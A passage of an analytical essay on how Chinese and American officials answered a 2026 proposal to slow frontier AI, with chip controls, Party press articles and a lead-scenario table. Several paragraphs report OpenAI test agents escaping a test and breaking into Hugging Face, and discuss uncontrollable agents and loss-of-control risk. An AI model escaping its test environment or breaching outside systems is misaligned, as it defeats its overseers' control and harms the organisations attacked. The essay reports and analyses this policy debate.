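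Chinese writers also see chips as a weakness for China. In a June article in a Party magazine, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), Yang (2026) wrote that China still depended on others for high-end training chips and was often in the awkward position of having to catch up when the technology moved to a new generation.

Yang was optimistic about the longer run, however, arguing that competition was shifting from the size of models to their use in industry, where China's factories, data and electricity supply give it an advantage. Yang also thought outside pressure might push Chinese developers to find methods that need less computing power. If this is right, a slowdown limited to the most advanced models might even suit China, which could keep using existing models in industry while the Americans waited. Neither Guo nor the experts in the Global Times considered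 this possibility.

Dropping the chip controls probably would not have persuaded China to accept a pause. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to one shaped by American companies. Su called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not put at risk after spending years narrowing the gap. China's latest five-year plan makes using AI one of its main development strategies, and local governments attract AI companies with funding and cheaper rent. But the controls made it easy for China to reject pacing without discussing its merits, much as Churchill's remark about Germany's "luxury" fleet helped German critics of his naval holiday.

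### Washington's answer

President Trump responded before Beijing did. On 13 September he played down calls for his administration to slow AI, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News. He also called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said on 15 September that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI labs should be held accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi cites Reuters for Johnson's and Bessent's remarks.

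The three men disagreed about the danger. Trump dismissed it, while Bessent wanted someone held accountable for it. But they agreed that the race with China mattered. The argument is that a slowdown would help China, which would keep working while the Americans held back. That worry is reasonable, and Guo's answer did nothing to ease it.

But Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, and Amodei had asked for slower progress without a halt to training. Amodei also shared the worry, telling CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. Part of his answer was the chip controls, which were meant to keep China far enough behind that American companies could delay somewhat without losing their lead.

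The controls were Amodei's reply to Americans who feared losing the lead, but they were also the best evidence for Chinese who thought he wanted to make that lead permanent. Looser controls might make the plan more acceptable in Beijing, but they would make it harder to defend in Washington.

### What each reading assumes about the gap

Suppose the United States leads by seven months, the average Epoch AI found. In a normal year, American developers make 12 months of progress, and Chinese developers make either 15 (catching up) or 9 (falling behind). The table shows the American lead a year later, in months of progress at the normal American speed.

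| | China is catching up | China is falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side slows down | 4 | 10 |
| Both sides go at half speed | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Only the United States goes at half speed | China leads by 2 | 4 |
| The United States goes at half speed, and tighter chip controls hold China to a third of its speed | 8 | 10 |

Ma's reading holds only if China is catching up, because then a slowdown by both sides leaves the United States with a lead of 5.5 months instead of 4. If China is falling behind, the same slowdown shortens the US lead by a month and a half, and Beijing should welcome it.

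Johnson's reading assumes that China keeps going. It holds whatever the trend, because the United States loses six months of its lead in either column if it slows down alone. An American who also objects to a slowdown that both sides observe has to believe either that China would cheat or that the American lead is growing.

With tighter chip controls added, the lead ends up longer than the original seven months in both columns. With those controls, China gains nothing from the slowdown even if it is falling behind, because the lead is ten months with or without the slowdown. Pairing the two policies therefore gave Beijing a reason to object whether it thought the gap was growing or shrinking.

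The third row probably exaggerates the cost of going alone, because Chinese developers would have less to copy from American models.

The two sides therefore disagree less about who is ahead than about who would slow down. Trump said that the United States was leading, and Yang admitted that China was often the one chasing. China's refusal might mean that its leaders expect to catch up, but it could equally mean that they do not believe American companies would keep their word, and Guo's answer fits either explanation.

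### What Chinese officials and Party writers want instead

Chinese officials rejected the slowdown but acknowledged AI's risks. Rao reports that on the same weekend as Amodei's essay, the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. That week China also published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, attacks on computer systems and recursive self-improvement. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the framework warns AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". The researcher Gabriel Wagner thought Amodei and the Chinese government had more common ground than people might assume.

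The fullest discussion of loss of control in the Party's press appeared on 24 July on the website of Qiushi, its leading theoretical journal. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), retold how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. The article cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely. It also cited the researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks people are projecting their own behavior onto machines. Zhong sided with those who consider the risk real.

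Zhong wanted companies to set clear limits on what agents may decide and do, and to keep records that let people trace the agents' actions. Zhong also called on leading developers to proceed cautiously and add guardrails to their models, and on governments to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Zhong criticized the United States for leaving too much to the market and the European Union for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation.

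Zhong wrote that the answer was "absolutely not" to refuse to develop and use AI, and that governance needed to speed up. The article did not call for a slowdown, and it proposed no pause in training, limit on computing power or agreement with the United States about the speed of progress. Zhong's request for prudence came closest to Amodei's position, but it specified no rate, date or threshold.

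This follows the line President Xi Jinping set a week earlier at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he said AI should run both fast and steadily, like a horse that can cover a thousand li (about 500 kilometers) in a day. Two days after the speech, 求是网's commentary *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the thousand-li horse of AI run both fast and steadily") added that being steady without being fast is stagnation, and that being fast without being steady is reckless. A Chinese official who publicly favored a slowdown would have to explain how it fits with Xi's call for AI to run fast.

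The position had not changed by 1 December. Zhang (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable system for AI development"), proposed rules for AI models at every stage from development and testing to retirement. High-risk systems would need special monitoring, records for auditors and a human who can step in, and some would need approval before entering the market. These rules could delay a product but would not limit how fast developers improve their models. Zhang also supported international cooperation on safety tests and emergencies, provided it protected China's security and development interests.

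Articles in the Party press show what the leadership is comfortable letting people read, but they are weaker evidence of what Chinese negotiators might accept in private.

### The claim that China wants AI arms control

Some American critics believe that China wants limits on AI for bad reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in a journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that China has a "strong preference" for international arms control on AI. Dodge has made a similar case about older weapons, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

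They give two reasons. The first is that Beijing intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies obey while the Chinese Communist Party ensured that Chinese companies did not. The second is that China knows it is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain a net advantage by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. They recommend that the United States go as fast as possible and deny China chips, software, cloud computing and talent.

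The second reason is the theory that trailing powers propose freezes, applied to AI. If it were right, we would expect China to have proposed limits on the most advanced models, or at least to have welcomed them when somebody else did. Its actual proposals look different:

- In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg describe the contents as international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks.
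- In July 2026 the government offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and promised to help 30 countries use a Chinese system for weather warnings.
- In September 2026 Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.
- Chinese officials also want the United Nations to have a central role in setting rules for AI.

None of these would cap the training, computing power or capabilities of AI models. Sharing models openly would spread the technology faster.

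China's response to Amodei is even harder to reconcile with the theory. The second step of his plan would have slowed American companies before any agreement with China. A government that wanted the leader to slow down could have praised this step, objected to the chip controls and said little about its own plans. Instead Guo complained of fearmongering, which probably helped Amodei's opponents in Washington.

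Dodge and Hochberg could reply that China judged the plan as a package and disliked it. They also write that China will join an agreement only if its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it. This may well be true, but it would explain a Chinese refusal as easily as a Chinese offer, so the events of September aren't evidence for or against it. It is also true of many other governments, and it is how Dodge and Hochberg would like the American government to behave.

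Their suspicion of the proposed organization is easier to support. They argue that it would let Beijing shape the rules and speed the spread of technology to China and its allies, which helps a country close behind the leader. Chinese writers are fairly open about wanting technology to spread, though they defend it as a safety measure. In August, Meng (2026) wrote in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Mastering the thousand-li horse of AI") that safety guardrails had stopped several closed models from helping to analyze the attack on Hugging Face. The company's engineers had to finish the investigation with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model running on their own machines. Meng concluded that fewer dangers can hide in code that more people can see.

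China seems to want an advantage from AI governance, but it is seeking access to technology and influence over the rules rather than a freeze. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would cheat on an agreement to limit AI development. They base this on its record with trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. Their claim is untested because no such agreement exists.

The Global Times experts claimed that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who want to speed it up share the aim of containing China. What Dodge, Hochberg and Amodei recommend also gives this reading some support. Dodge and Hochberg oppose any slowdown at home and want stricter limits on China. Amodei wants a slowdown at home, but he also supports chip controls, on which the three would agree.

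### What the two governments agreed

Xi visited Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese State Council confirmed this the next day in nearly the same words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements side by side. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the agreement isn't limited to systems that outperform people. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported few breakthroughs from the visit.

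Guo was much warmer about the dialogue than about pacing. On 28 September he called it an "important pathway" and said China was ready to maintain exchanges with the United States as part of building a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Bessent said future talks could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and how to keep terrorists and other private groups from using AI to obtain cyber and biological weapons.

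Both governments could accept these topics because neither would fall behind by discussing them. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, an American official could use an incident channel to explain that the attack came from a runaway test before Beijing concluded that the United States had ordered it. In the same October column, Thorbecke went further, arguing for a slower race and direct channels for companies and researchers in both countries to share safety information.

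The two presidents still spoke about AI very differently. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi was more measured and said it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*. They confirmed they would meet twice more that year, at summits in China and the United States.

Trump agreed to discuss the risks of AI soon after calling fears of extinction a "hoax". But neither government mentioned how fast AI should improve in its text on the dialogue and the incident channel.
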